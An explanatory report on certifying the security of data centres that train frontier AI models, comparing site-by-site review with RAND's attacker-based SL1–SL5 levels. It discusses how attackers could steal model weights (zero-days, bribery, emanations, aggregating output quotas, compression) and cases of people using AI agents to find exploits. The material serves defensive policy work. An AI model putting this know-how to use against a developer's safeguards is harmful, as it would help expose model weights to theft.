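# Certifying the security of data centres that train frontier AI models: site-by-site approval or fixed levels set by attacker resources

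## What is being protected, and two ways to certify a site

A frontier AI model matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time. Developers train these models in specialised data centres. Training produces a file of numbers, called the model weights, and anyone who has this file can run the model. Criminals, rival companies and foreign intelligence services all have reasons to want this file. Governments and researchers have therefore begun to ask how an operator could show an outsider that its site would withstand attackers of a given strength. The usual answer is certification, in which an independent assessor examines the site and vouches for its security.

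Reviewers could judge each site on its own plan and weaknesses. Alternatively, a government or standards body could publish fixed security levels, each meant to withstand an attacker with given resources, and have sites checked against them. Regulators of chemical plants, nuclear power stations and secure government rooms faced this choice long before AI developers did, and they did not all choose the same approach.

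### The parts of a training site

*AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), divides the computing side of an AI data centre into four zones. The computing zone holds the accelerators, chips such as graphics processing units (GPUs) that do the calculations for training. Fast networks connect these chips within and between racks so that they work as a single machine. The storage zone holds the training data and checkpoints, which are copies of the partly trained model saved at intervals so that training can resume after a failure. Users, administrators and outside data enter through the access zone. Staff use the management zone to schedule jobs, grant permissions and monitor for problems.

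The management zone is small but important. Each server has a baseboard management controller, a small separate processor that administrators use to restart the machine, change its start-up settings or update its firmware (the built-in software that runs beneath the operating system). The controller works independently of the operating system, so an intruder who controls it can bypass many of the usual defences.

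Besides the computers, a data centre has a fence, a building, a power and cooling plant with its own control systems, staff and suppliers. Guo and Tomlinson leave all of these to separate work, but a certificate for a whole site has to cover them, since an attacker may find it easier to bribe a technician than to break into a network.

### What an attacker may want

The most obvious target for a thief is a model's weights, which RAND, an American research organisation, describes in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) as the parameters that encode the model's core capabilities. A leading closed model, one whose weights the developer keeps private, costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and a thief who copies the weights avoids that expense. A developer that runs a model on its own machines can refuse harmful requests, watch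 for misuse and close accounts. It loses that control over a stolen copy, which nobody can recall. Whoever holds the copy can remove the safeguards and is not subject to the commercial or legal pressures that restrain the developer.

Model weights are unusually easy to guard for something so valuable. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), describes them as "uniquely defensible" because they run to terabytes. No one can memorise or dictate that much data, and sending it out unnoticed takes time, depending on the speed of the outgoing connection. A link that carries ten gigabits a second moves a two-terabyte file (16 trillion bits) in about 27 minutes. If a gateway caps outgoing traffic at one megabit a second, the same transfer takes 185 days, which gives defenders far longer to notice it. Guo and Tomlinson mention limits of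 this kind as an option for high-security sites.

The size of the weights is a weaker barrier than that arithmetic implies. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, argue that an attacker can smuggle weights out of a data centre more easily by compressing the file. A tenfold reduction, for example, would cut the 185 days to less than 19. A cap on network traffic also does not stop an employee from copying the file to a portable drive and walking out with it. The certificate that covers network equipment should therefore also cover searches at the door and control of storage devices.

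Research ideas have no comparable defence. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a later RAND study, observes that some of the most important techniques are compact enough to leak through an overheard phone call. It also notes that a stolen weight file gives immediate use of one model, while a stolen training technique can improve every model the thief builds afterwards, provided the thief has the chips, data and engineers to apply it. Such ideas are held in code, documents, chat messages and people's heads, many of them far from the data centre, so certifying the site can do a lot to protect weights but fairly little to protect ideas.

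An attacker might also tamper with the model instead of stealing it, by poisoning the training data or altering a checkpoint. Guo and Tomlinson cite research in which attacks on GPU memory substantially reduced a model's accuracy. Limiting outgoing traffic does not prevent tampering, because the attacker needs to get something in.

An attacker may instead want to shut the site down. A single server failure can halt a training run that has lasted weeks, and an attack on power or cooling can do the same without touching a computer. The American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) treats uninterrupted computing as a national security priority, on the grounds that US government and defence systems increasingly depend on it.

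A site can be strong against one of these aims and weak against another, so anyone who certifies it first needs a threat model: a statement of who may attack, with what resources, by what routes and for what purpose.

### The record of thefts

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that there were no confirmed, publicly documented thefts of model weights as of December 2025. Several related incidents came to light in 2026, but none exposed weights. Fortune (2026) reported in April that outsiders had gained access to Mythos, an Anthropic model with restricted availability. One person Fortune interviewed concluded that China must already have gained access too, but this is a guess, and using a model does not give the user its weights. A few weeks earlier, Anthropic had released some 500,000 lines of source code for its programming tool Claude Code through a packaging error.

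The leak appears in an entry in the OECD's incident monitor, *Anthropic Faces AI Model Theft by Chinese Firms* (2026). The "theft" in the title is distillation, in which a company sends a rival's model questions in bulk and trains its own model on the answers. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, accused DeepSeek, Alibaba and four other Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens (fragments of text) this way since at least late 2024. Distillation can copy much of what a model does without taking its weights. Defenders have to look for it in customer requests, and a stronger fence around the training site would not stop it.

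The lack of confirmed thefts is weak evidence that none has happened. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so the owner may never notice the theft. When IAPS reviewed the field, most AI companies had no duty to report security incidents. OpenAI had chosen not to tell the authorities about a significant breach in 2023 because it judged that the attacker was acting alone. Intruders have also got into Microsoft's email systems. For now, the case for certification rests mostly on what capable attackers could do, and there is very little history of losses to check it against.

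### What ordinary certificates leave open

Data centre operators already collect security certificates. Two of the most common frameworks are SOC 2, under which an accounting firm reports on whether a company's safeguards meet general criteria, and ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information-security risks. Both leave companies largely free to assess their own risks and choose controls (individual security requirements) to suit them. A company that planned for careless staff and petty criminals can therefore hold the same certificate as one that planned for a foreign intelligence service, and a customer cannot tell from the certificate which attackers the site would withstand.

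These frameworks are also poorly suited to training clusters. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) compares widely used standards, including SOC 2 and ISO 27001, with the needs of a data centre that one company owns and uses only to train frontier models. Its main finding is that the standards "were not designed to secure the AI training context". Conventional defences focus on traffic entering or leaving a data centre. In a training cluster, the vast majority of traffic runs between accelerators inside the data centre, at volumes that can make normal monitoring infeasible, and the networks linking the accelerators have no natural inspection points.

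Existing standards also do not define weights and checkpoints as critical data, although each checkpoint is a portable copy of the model. Few data centre standards require enough protection against emanations, the radio, electrical or acoustic signals that leak information from running equipment, except at sites that handle classified work. The response to an intrusion is also different, because shutting down a cluster to contain the damage wastes very expensive computing time.

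The think tank considers the old standards effective in the settings they were written for, and many of their controls carry over to AI training sites. It recommends starting from NIST's general catalogue of controls and writing an overlay, a list of additions and changes for these sites. The think tank finds that, until an overlay exists, operators must either treat a training site as an ordinary data centre or improvise their own controls. An overlay would adapt the controls to training sites, but somebody would still have to decide which attacker they should stop.

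### Two ways to certify a site

To compare the two approaches, suppose a developer plans a training site at Ashby. It will have one hall of accelerators, a public road 40 metres from the wall, and a cooling contractor who adjusts the chillers remotely.

In site-by-site certification, a reviewer decides whether to approve a facility by judging its own threats, security plan and defences. The developer writes a threat model for Ashby and a matching security plan, and the reviewer studies both and inspects the site. She accepts the road because the wall on that side is thick and the equipment behind it is well shielded. She rejects the contractor's remote connection and requires the contractor to work on the premises. The developer could not have been sure of either decision in advance. When it builds a second site, with a different road and a different contractor, a reviewer has to assess everything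 again and may decide differently.

A pre-certified level is a published set of requirements, tied in advance to a stated attacker, that any site can be built to and checked against. The best-known attempt to define such levels for model weights is RAND's five-level scale, SL1 to SL5. Suppose a level meant to stop organised criminals requires 50 metres of clear ground around the hall, two people's approval for any access to the weights, and no remote control of cooling. The developer reads the requirements before buying the land and moves the planned hall ten metres to comply. An assessor, the person or firm that tests the site and reports to whoever decides on certification, later checks Ashby against the requirements. The developer can then reuse the design at its next site with a fair idea of whether it will be certified.

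If the hall is already built when the level is published, however, Ashby fails the road requirement no matter how thick its wall is, unless the rules allow for equivalent protection. An assessor could also pass a site that should fail. If a disused drainage tunnel runs under the hall and the people who wrote the level never thought of tunnels, an assessor who keeps strictly to the list will pass the site. A reviewer who isn't bound by the list might find the tunnel, depending on her skill and the time she has.

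Fixed levels are meant to make certification predictable, while individual review is meant to fit it to the site. Predictability helps a developer that has to commit billions of dollars to a building before anyone can inspect it, and it lets customers compare sites. Fit matters most where sites differ in ways that affect security. A regulator could also combine the two approaches, for instance by defining the same attacker for every site and leaving each operator to argue how its own site would stop that attacker.

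### Design, built facility and operation

Under either approach, a certificate can cover a design on paper, a finished building, or the way people run the building over time. The data centre industry already certifies these separately for reliability. Uptime Institute's *Tier Certification* sets four published tiers, from sites that must shut down for maintenance to sites that keep running when any single piece of equipment fails. The tiers concern outages, not attacks, but the same separation applies to security. The periods in the table come from Uptime Institute's *Award Terms and Conditions*, and the last column gives the security equivalent.

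| Object of the certificate | What Uptime's reviewers examine | How long it lasts | What a security assessor would examine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Design documents | Two years | Planned networks, barriers and access points |
| Built facility | Installed equipment, with performance tests on site | Until someone modifies the facility | Whether locks, network filters and shielding match the plans and work |
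| Operation | How managers and staff run the site | One to three years, depending on the grade | Staff vetting, access approvals, updates and response to alarms |

Security is harder to test than reliability, which an engineer can check by switching off a cooling unit and seeing whether the site keeps running. An assessor cannot arrange an attack by a real foreign intelligence service, so they have to hire a team to play the attacker or reason from what such an attacker could probably do.

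Fixed levels have an advantage at the design stage, since an assessor can approve a standard design before anyone has chosen a site. That advantage shrinks once the data centre is built. Guo and Tomlinson write that hardware in the newest AI data centres fails daily and sometimes hourly, so staff are constantly replacing parts. Whoever runs the scheme has to specify which changes require a new inspection, because a certificate that lapsed with every replacement would rarely be valid, and one that never lapsed would soon be out of date.

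Operation is the part most likely to change after certification. At Ashby, a manager might restore the cooling contractor's remote connection during a heatwave, three months after the site was certified, and forget to remove it. The drawings would still be sound and the walls would still match them, but an annual inspection might miss the connection. Guo and Tomlinson note that traditional audits rely on "point-in-time snapshots", and they want operators to add continuous, automated monitoring and compliance checks, built in from the earliest stages of a site's development.

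## The RAND scale: five levels set by what the attacker can spend

The five-level scale for model weights comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, which Sella Nevo and five colleagues wrote for RAND in 2024. By then several AI companies had promised to tighten security as their models grew more capable, and their policies often described each level of security by the kind of attacker it should stop. They had not yet worked out which measures would stop those attackers. RAND wanted to match measures to attackers, so that a company and a government official could talk about protection against organised criminals and mean roughly the same thing.

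NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, like SOC 2 and ISO 27001, lets each organisation set its own requirements. RAND accepts that this can suit a company whose security failures would mostly hurt itself, but a failure at a frontier developer would also hurt the public. RAND therefore tied each level to an attacker and a list of suggested measures, much as older standards for industrial equipment and encryption devices do.

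### Five categories of attacker

RAND ranks attackers by "operational capacity", or OC. The figures below are rough upper limits, so an operation belongs to the lowest category whose description it doesn't exceed.

| Category | People | Time | Budget | Skill | What they start with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | 1 | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Some limited professional expertise in information security | Nothing |
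| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | 1 | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Broadly capable in information security | Personal attack infrastructure |
| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | 10 | Several months | Up to $1 million | Experienced professionals | Major attack infrastructure. Insiders have far less skill and money, but significant access |
| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 | A year | Up to $10 million | Experience across several professions, including hacking, recruiting informants and physical operations | Vast infrastructure and state resources, such as legal cover and the ability to intercept communications |
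| OC5: top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000 | Years | Up to $1 billion | Years ahead of what is publicly known | State-level infrastructure and access built up over decades |

Each row describes an operation, so the same organisation can fall under different levels. A skilled criminal group counts as OC2 when it attacks thousands of companies at random and as OC3 when it spends months on one of them. RAND estimates that the most capable states can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year. OC5 covers only the handful of operations they care about most. The level of attack a site faces therefore depends partly on how much an attacker wants what it holds. If the developer at Ashby trains a model that a foreign government comes to regard as a military threat, that government's intelligence service could move from an OC4 operation to an OC5 one even if nothing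 at the site has changed.

The budget column is least informative for states. Ten million dollars split among 100 people for a year is $100,000 each, which would hardly cover the salaries of experienced specialists in a rich country, let alone their equipment. The figure makes sense only because it covers a single operation. A state that has already built its hacking tools and planted its informants can reuse them for very little money, and RAND warns that pricing an attack from scratch makes states look weaker than they are.

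Insiders are hard to place in a ranking by resources. A disgruntled researcher may have no budget or hacking skill, yet can open files that ten outsiders would need months to reach. RAND put insiders in OC3 because defending against them takes about as much investment as defending against a criminal syndicate, even though the measures only partly overlap. As a result, the second security level offers no assurance against insiders, whom RAND considers one of the biggest risks to a system at that level.

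### Thirty-eight ways to reach the weights

RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts. Six were national security officials, six came from the security industry, two specialised in insider threats, and 18 worked or had worked for frontier AI companies. This last group knew the systems well, but many of them worked for the companies that would have to pay for any new requirements.

With the experts' help and a review of published incidents, RAND compiled 38 attack vectors, meaning distinct methods that bring a thief closer to the weights. It sorted them into nine groups:

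- running unauthorised code;
- stealing or misusing passwords and other credentials;
- breaking the access control system;
- going around that system, for example by finding a less secure copy of the data;
- attacks specific to AI, such as tampering with machine-learning software;
- reaching data or networks by unusual routes, including wiretaps and emanations;
- physical entry;
- attacks through suppliers;
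- human intelligence, such as bribery and extortion.

RAND normally listed an attack method only if it had documented real-world use. It also included some methods that most of the experts who commented thought likely to appear soon, and a few that several experts said states already use in secret.

The list covers only theft. RAND left out the poisoning of training data and did not study attacks that shut a site down. A level on this scale therefore does not show that a site is protected against sabotage, though some of the same measures may help prevent it.

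The experts then judged how likely each kind of attacker was to succeed with each method. A score of 1 stands for a chance of up to 20 per cent and a score of 5 for more than 80 per cent, with steps of 20 points between them. Three rows from RAND's table show how the scores rise with resources:

| Method | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and exploiting a single zero-day | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
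| Bribing or persuading an employee | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Side-channel attacks, including reading emanations | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

A zero-day is a software flaw that the vendor doesn't yet know about and so hasn't fixed. RAND found market prices between $10,000 and $2.5 million, depending on the product. An OC1 attacker cannot afford one, and the cheapest would use up an OC2 attacker's entire budget. With $1 million and ten professionals, an OC3 group can buy some zero-days and look for others itself, while states can stockpile them.

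The score for bribery jumps from 1 to 4 between OC2 and OC3, probably partly because RAND rated each mixed category by whichever member was best at the method. OC3 includes criminal syndicates, which have cash and few scruples, and insiders who may accept bribes.

Attackers need more resources to exploit emanations than to use any other route. At Ashby, an eavesdropper on the public road would need specialised equipment and the skill to pick out useful signals from a hall full of machines, and even an OC5 team gets only a moderate score.

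Ten of the table's 38 methods score above 1 for an OC1 attacker, 15 for OC2 and 29 for OC3. The large increase at OC3 suggests that the step from lone hackers to organised groups and insiders changes a defender's job more than any other. Eight more methods score above 1 at OC4, including armed break-ins and placing an agent on the staff, and OC5 adds only a military takeover. The two state categories differ mainly in reliability, with nine methods having a better than 80 per cent chance of success at OC4 and 20 at OC5.

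A RAND score reflects the chance that a method brings the attacker closer to the weights, not the chance of theft, which usually takes several steps. If a theft takes three independent steps, each with a 70 per cent chance of success, it succeeds about a third of the time. A method with a 10 per cent chance scores only 1, but ten independent attempts would succeed at least once 65 per cent of the time. Repeated attempts matter most for amateurs, who are the most numerous attackers.

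### From scores to security levels

RAND defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each as the security needed against the attacker category of the same number. Each level has a benchmark, which lists the measures RAND estimates to be the minimum. A measure first appears in the lowest level whose attacker scores above 1 for the method the measure counters.

Under this rule, defences against single zero-days begin at SL2, defences against bribery at SL3 and defences against emanations at SL4. The finished benchmarks largely follow the rule, with a programme to detect insider threats first appearing at SL3 and protection against the simplest attacks on emanations at SL4. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

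Besides using the scores, RAND revised the lists over several rounds of consultation to account for how measures interact and how much redundancy a site needs. An attacker with many zero-days may get through several defences in a row, so RAND asks for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. The figure of eight is an expert judgement and can't be derived from the scores in the table.

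In broad terms, SL1 is the security a company gets by using modern cloud services sensibly, and SL2 applies good industry practice across the organisation. SL3 sharply limits the people and programs that can touch the weights, while SL4 and SL5 isolate the weights in ways that disrupt ordinary work. RAND says a system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" the attacker it is designed for, or most of that attacker's operations, but a system at SL5 only "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most of them. In 2024 RAND considered SL5 unachievable with the technology then available.

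### How much weight the scale can bear

RAND describes its attacker categories as thresholds along a continuum. A group of 30 people with $3 million exceeds the OC3 figures but falls well short of OC4. SL3 was not designed to stop such a group, and SL4 would require far more security than is needed to stop it. A regulator might reasonably accept this gap, since any five-step scale will have some. But it should not tell the public that an SL3 site is safe from "criminals", because the richest criminal groups may exceed the OC3 threshold.

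RAND based the feasibility scores on expert judgement. Most experts commented on only a minority of the methods, and some gave ranges or remarks instead of numbers. RAND settled on what it calls a "center of mass" of their opinions and overruled experts only where known incidents contradicted them. The experts largely agreed about ordinary hacking but disagreed widely about physical entry, suppliers, human intelligence and what states can do in general.

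Emanations were among the most disputed methods. The score for OC4 is 2, but if the experts had been slightly more sceptical and given it a 1, RAND's rule would have moved the first requirement for protection against emanations from SL4 to SL5. A developer might therefore want stronger evidence before deciding whether to pay for shielding an entire hall.

The benchmarks have the same weakness. Experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 and differed over details of SL3. They disagreed fundamentally about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would already stop everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. They also disagreed about limits on outgoing data, which are meant to slow the theft of terabytes of weights. Some considered them extremely useful and cheap, while others thought them ineffective and harmful to legitimate use.

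RAND also did not test the benchmarks. The experts mostly scored attacks against an average technology company with SL1 security, except for methods that exist to defeat a particular defence. The scores therefore help identify which attacks a site should prepare for, but they can't show whether the SL3 measures would stop ten professionals with $1 million. RAND suspects that its scores are, if anything, too low, because most state operations never become public.

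RAND itself states that the benchmarks are "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime" and expects to see them corrected. Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary from the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the study, calls them "preliminary". Designers nevertheless now aim for these benchmarks. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes purpose-built SL5 facilities for running trained models.

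To turn the scale into a certificate, somebody would have to add pass-or-fail tests and decide what happens when a site meets a goal by other means. RAND allows that an organisation may meet a goal that way and still be secure. The fixed levels therefore leave room for the kind of judgement a reviewer exercises in site-by-site certification, but RAND does not say who would exercise it.

### When AI agents do the work

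Headcount and budget were sensible proxies for an attacker's capability while skilled hackers were scarce. Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, lists the difficulty of assembling enough experts as one reason cyberattacks have rarely had lasting strategic effects. AI agents, models that carry out long tasks by running commands and reacting to the results, can now supply some of that expertise for the price of computing time.

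Two RAND studies published four weeks apart show how fast this changed. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 157 people, run between September 2025 and January 2026. Half had access to AI models released in 2025 and half had no AI access. Novices with AI did somewhat better on the easiest attack, but most differences were not statistically significant, and almost nobody in either group completed the harder attacks.

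Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, then gave the same challenges to Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code, running models that were publicly available in April 2026. The agent solved each challenge in under an hour, and all of them together cost less than $20. The researchers' plain instructions contained no real hacking knowledge, and they stepped in only when a process froze. An OC1 attacker has several days and up to $1,000, so the whole exercise used less than 2 per cent of the maximum budget.

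These tests were puzzles on vulnerable machines that nobody was defending. Sperisen and colleagues point out that AI may also be helping defenders, which such tests don't measure. They still think it reasonable to assume that novices will be able to exploit many outdated systems very soon, if they can't already.

Real attacks support the same conclusion. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* argues that AI has "collapsed the labor and tooling gap" between state operations and individuals. *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* (Otto, 2026) describes the cases behind this claim. In an operation partly run by undergraduates at a Chinese university, Claude searched for software flaws around the clock, and one line of work on network equipment produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. In another case, which Anthropic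 links to the criminal group ShinyHunters, intruders went from one stolen developer credential to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours.

Anthropic picked these cases because they were its most striking, and a possible zero-day may turn out to be harmless. Even so, the students' results are hard to reconcile with RAND's table. The students were closest in headcount and probable budget to OC2, which RAND gives at most a 40 per cent chance of exploiting even one zero-day. RAND marked seven methods as liable to change very quickly, including social engineering (tricking staff into helping) and all five attacks specific to AI, but the search for zero-days was not among them.

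Google counted 22 exploited zero-days in August 2026, compared with a monthly average of eight in 2025, according to Otto (2026) in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*. The attack in the title used a system that compares popular software before and after each security update, works out which flaw the vendor fixed, then writes and launches an exploit, with no human involved at any stage.

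The system was fast but left many traces for investigators. That would be a serious handicap at a well-monitored training site, where a thief has to stay unnoticed long enough to move terabytes of data. None of the victims in these cases was a frontier training site, so the evidence is mainly relevant to RAND's scores, which assume the target is an ordinary company. It is much weaker evidence that a small group could now defeat SL3 or SL4 defences.

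AI agents also can't do large parts of an intelligence service's work. Twelve of RAND's 38 methods involve physical entry or pressure on people, and an agent can't give its user legal cover, a tap on a telephone exchange or an informant who joined the company five years ago. A small group with good agents may therefore be as capable as an OC4 attacker at searching for software flaws but no better than an OC2 attacker at reading emanations or getting past a guard.

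Such a group doesn't fit RAND's single ranking, because each category by definition includes all the abilities of those below it. AI could widen this mismatch. IAPS's *Highly Autonomous Cyber-Capable Agents* examines future systems that could run entire campaigns at the level of top criminal or state-affiliated groups. One person with such a system would count as OC1 by headcount but might achieve the results of an OC4 attacker. In an essay for the think tank IFP, researchers who developed the RAND scale say they expect AI to empower attackers with fewer resources.

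One answer is to drop the single ranking. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), written for developers deciding whether to release a model's weights, describes attackers by six attributes. This reflects the differences between attackers more accurately, but it is a poor basis for certificates. Even three grades per attribute would produce 729 possible attacker profiles, and customers could no longer compare sites at a glance.

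It would be simpler to keep the five levels and rescore the methods at regular intervals. RAND's table already describes attackers by what they can do, and its rule for placing measures would determine which ones have to move. For example, OC2 now scores 1 for access to large numbers of zero-days, so defences against that method begin at SL3. If experts raised the score to 2, those defences would move down to SL2, and an SL2 site without them would no longer meet the level, though nothing at the site had changed. Certificates would therefore need to state which edition of the scores they were based on, and the scheme would need to set a deadline for sites to meet the new requirements.

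### What a certificate for one building leaves out

When Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended the scale to research ideas in July 2026, they kept the 2024 attacker definitions word for word, including the headcounts and budgets. Their expert workshop had taken place in May 2025, before most of the evidence about agents existed. What they changed was the list of methods. They counted 44, of which 38 came from the earlier study. The six additions are:

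- poisoning data so that a model later gives ideas away;
- exploiting former employees;
- drawing staff out in conversation;
- watching or listening from outside the premises;
- doing the same from inside;
- reading a screen over somebody's shoulder.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues again propose five levels for ideas, to be used alongside those for weights. A company can aim for level 4 for its weights, for example, and level 2 for its ideas. The experts worried most about people. Several routes to ideas, including exposed passwords and former employees, looked feasible even for OC1 attackers, because they depend more on the defender's mistakes than on the attacker's skill.

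The main defence is compartmentalisation, which means dividing knowledge so that few people hold a complete idea. At level 2, the company shares sensitive work only with the teams that need it. At level 4, encryption separates the compartments. At level 5, the company bars anyone from belonging to two of the most sensitive compartments, ends remote work on protected ideas, restricts travel and provides living quarters on site.

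From SL2 upwards, the weights must stay on servers, which an assessor at the data centre can find and examine. To certify the protection of ideas, the assessor would have to examine the whole company, including how it hires people and what happens when they leave. A certificate for Ashby should therefore name the asset as well as the attacker. For example, it might cover only the protection of weights held at the site against OC3 attackers.

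Even that claim depends on security at the developer's other sites. RAND's benchmarks for weights cover research and serving customers as well as training, and developers may do each in a different place. OC4 attackers have a better than 80 per cent chance of success when they look for a less secure copy of sensitive data. If the developer trains its model at Ashby and then copies the weights to a weaker site to serve customers, an intelligence service has little reason to attack Ashby.

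## Level 3: protection against criminals and insiders

SL3 is meant to stop OC3 attackers, who include criminal hacking groups, well-funded terrorists, industrial spies and disgruntled employees. RAND tells defenders to assume that such an attacker already has some unexpected advantage. The attacker may work for the company, have a zero-day, or have spent longer studying the system than its builders did. On that assumption, defenders can't count on keeping every intruder out, so most SL3 measures limit what one person, program or stolen account can do once inside.

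### Using the weights without copying them

At SL3 a developer keeps its model weights in a few centrally managed places, perhaps one each for training, research and serving customers. It doesn't use the machines that hold them for less sensitive work, and those machines run nothing for other organisations. The developer may still rent machines from a cloud provider if the network carries only sensitive data. RAND's example is Amazon's GovCloud, as opposed to its standard service.

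Researchers still have to work with the weights, but even authorised staff are not allowed to read the weight file directly. They use an interface that makes copying hard, and RAND offers three designs for it.

One way to limit access to the model weights is to allow it only through functions that the security team has checked. A service for customers, for example, can accept and return only text. Unsafe functions can be hard to spot. A function that returns one weight at a time looks harmless, but an employee can call it repeatedly until they have the whole file.

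Another design lets approved researchers run any code on a server that can send out very little data. Suppose the model at Ashby takes up one terabyte. RAND suggests limiting total output each year to less than 1 per cent of the weights' size, which here means 10 gigabytes. It also suggests giving each researcher a monthly quota of one gigabyte, with perhaps 50 accounts. One dishonest researcher would need 83 years to copy the weights. But the 50 quotas together allow 600 gigabytes a year, 60 times the suggested limit, so an attacker who controlled every account could copy the weights in 20 months.

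The thief may not need to copy the whole file, because compression shrinks it and part of a model may be enough to be dangerous. RAND therefore advises companies to assume that a useful copy is at most a tenth of the model's size in memory. The 50 accounts would need only two months to copy 100 gigabytes. An assessor at Ashby should check the combined limit for all accounts against the compressed size of the model.

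In the third design, engineers can work with the weights however they like on an isolated network, in a room where security staff stop anyone from bringing in or removing electronic devices. This suits research that needs the most flexibility, but it costs more and is difficult to expand.

These rules would disrupt research. RAND notes that popular software for debugging models and studying their inner workings needs full access to the weights, so it fails all three tests. A developer would have to rebuild those tools or have its researchers work in the isolated room.

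### Limits on staff

RAND suggests letting at most 100 people use the server with limited output, 50 use the isolated network and 20 make copies. If all 100 people on the limited server had the one-gigabyte quota, the possible leak would be twice the figure above. Several people, including a senior executive, must approve each full copy. Staff must renew their permissions periodically, and no outside service may access the weights.

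At least two people must approve any change to sensitive code. RAND considers it critical that nobody can bypass this rule, for instance with an emergency command that forces a change through. Security staff also review sensitive actions before they take effect, which may cause long delays.

The company checks the background of every employee and screens those with access to weights or sensitive systems every six months. It also trains staff to notice and report worrying behaviour. RAND cites a US Department of Defense finding that in almost 40 per cent of cases where an employee was convicted of taking data, people had noticed something wrong before the arrest. The figure covers only employees who were caught, so it may overstate how often colleagues can spot a careful thief.

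Wherever possible, software enforces the rules so the company doesn't have to rely on people remembering them. For example, it can disable links in outside emails and block unapproved devices from USB ports. RAND illustrates the point with the millions of messages meant for US military addresses, which end in .mil, that people mistakenly sent to Mali's .ml domain.

### Monitoring and testing

Automated systems look for unusual traffic, such as a jump in volume or a model returning large amounts of unreadable output. People also inspect a sample of sensitive activity. The company adds up activity across each user's sessions and across all users, since an attacker could spread a theft over many small sessions or hundreds of fake accounts. The same checks help catch distillation.

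The security team keeps a protected master copy of all software that affects the security of the weights, and frequently compares the running versions with it. The team corrects any differences, which may come from an intruder or an honest mistake. It also sets traps, such as a fake weights file on a poorly secured server, and receives an alert if anyone opens the file. According to RAND, many experts consider such traps ineffective.

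SL2 already requires a test by an accredited outside firm. At SL3 the testers must be good enough to imitate an OC3 attacker, and the company gives them much more help, including its designs, its code, an employee's login details and anything else they ask for that would let them test another part of the system. They test each of the site's two security layers as though the other had failed completely, and if either layer breaks, the site fails the test.

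This test is demanding, but it fits the assumption behind SL3. A real insider starts with a login and some knowledge of the code, so a team that spends its whole budget breaking in from outside would reveal little about what an insider could do.

### The building and its suppliers

Every route from a public space to the machines must pass through at least two locked doors or staffed checkpoints. Guards look for intruders about once an hour, and a team searches for unauthorised devices about once a month. The developer runs security itself or hires a high-end security firm, and may not leave it to the building's owner.

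Ashby's road would not rule out SL3, because RAND sets no minimum distance between the hall and public land. The cooling contractor is a bigger problem. Any supplier whose staff, code or services could reach sensitive material must have security that matches the developer's, and every device on the network, including thermostats, must follow the developer's security policy. One of the real cases RAND cites is the 2013 theft of customer data from the US retailer Target, where the thieves got in through a heating and air-conditioning contractor.

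An assessor therefore couldn't approve Ashby by looking at Ashby alone. The contractor might serve dozens of ordinary office buildings and have no reason to screen its technicians or buy better equipment. The developer could pay it to improve, bring the work in-house, or isolate the contractor's connection from important systems.

### What SL3 leaves exposed

SL3 does not cover the methods that RAND's experts thought only states could use, such as reading emanations. The measures that RAND adds at SL4 reveal some less obvious gaps:

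- **Other ways out.** The SL3 limit on outgoing data applies to some of the interfaces to the weights. An intruder who gets beneath those interfaces may find a faster connection. SL4 limits every connection in hardware, for example with cables that can carry only so much data.
- **Two hijacked computers.** An attacker who controls two employees' machines could propose a harmful change on one and approve it on the other overnight. SL4 adds a wait of at least 24 hours so that other staff can see the change and block it.
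- **Phones and other devices.** SL3 relies on periodic searches, while SL4 bans digital devices from the area around the weights.
- **Tampered hardware.** SL3 asks the company to buy from reputable suppliers. SL4 requires an audit of the code inside the hardware, and RAND names network cards and GPUs as a particularly large gap.

A criminal group could plausibly exploit the first two gaps, especially now that AI agents can do more of the technical work. Hijacking two computers takes skill and patience, but not the resources of an intelligence service. A certifier who wanted SL3 to protect against such groups might therefore add SL4's 24-hour wait, which imposes little burden, without requiring the rest of SL4.

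### From a benchmark to a standard

RAND has begun to present SL3 as a standard in its own right. The agenda for NIST's July workshop on AI data centre security (NIST, 2026) lists a talk by RAND's Jair Aguirre called "RAND SL3 Standard", but it gives no controls and no method for showing compliance. The 2024 benchmark indicates what such a standard would have to settle, because it mixes requirements that an assessor could measure with others that two competent assessors might judge differently.

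| Area | What an assessor could measure | What an assessor would have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Critical updates within two days on personal devices and seven days on production systems | Whether code that touches the weights uses as little outside software as possible |
| Interfaces | Total data sent out, and the number of people with access | Whether a function is "difficult to abuse" for copying weights |
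| Security team | At least two dozen people or 5 per cent of headcount, whichever is larger | Whether their experience comes from "leading organizations" |
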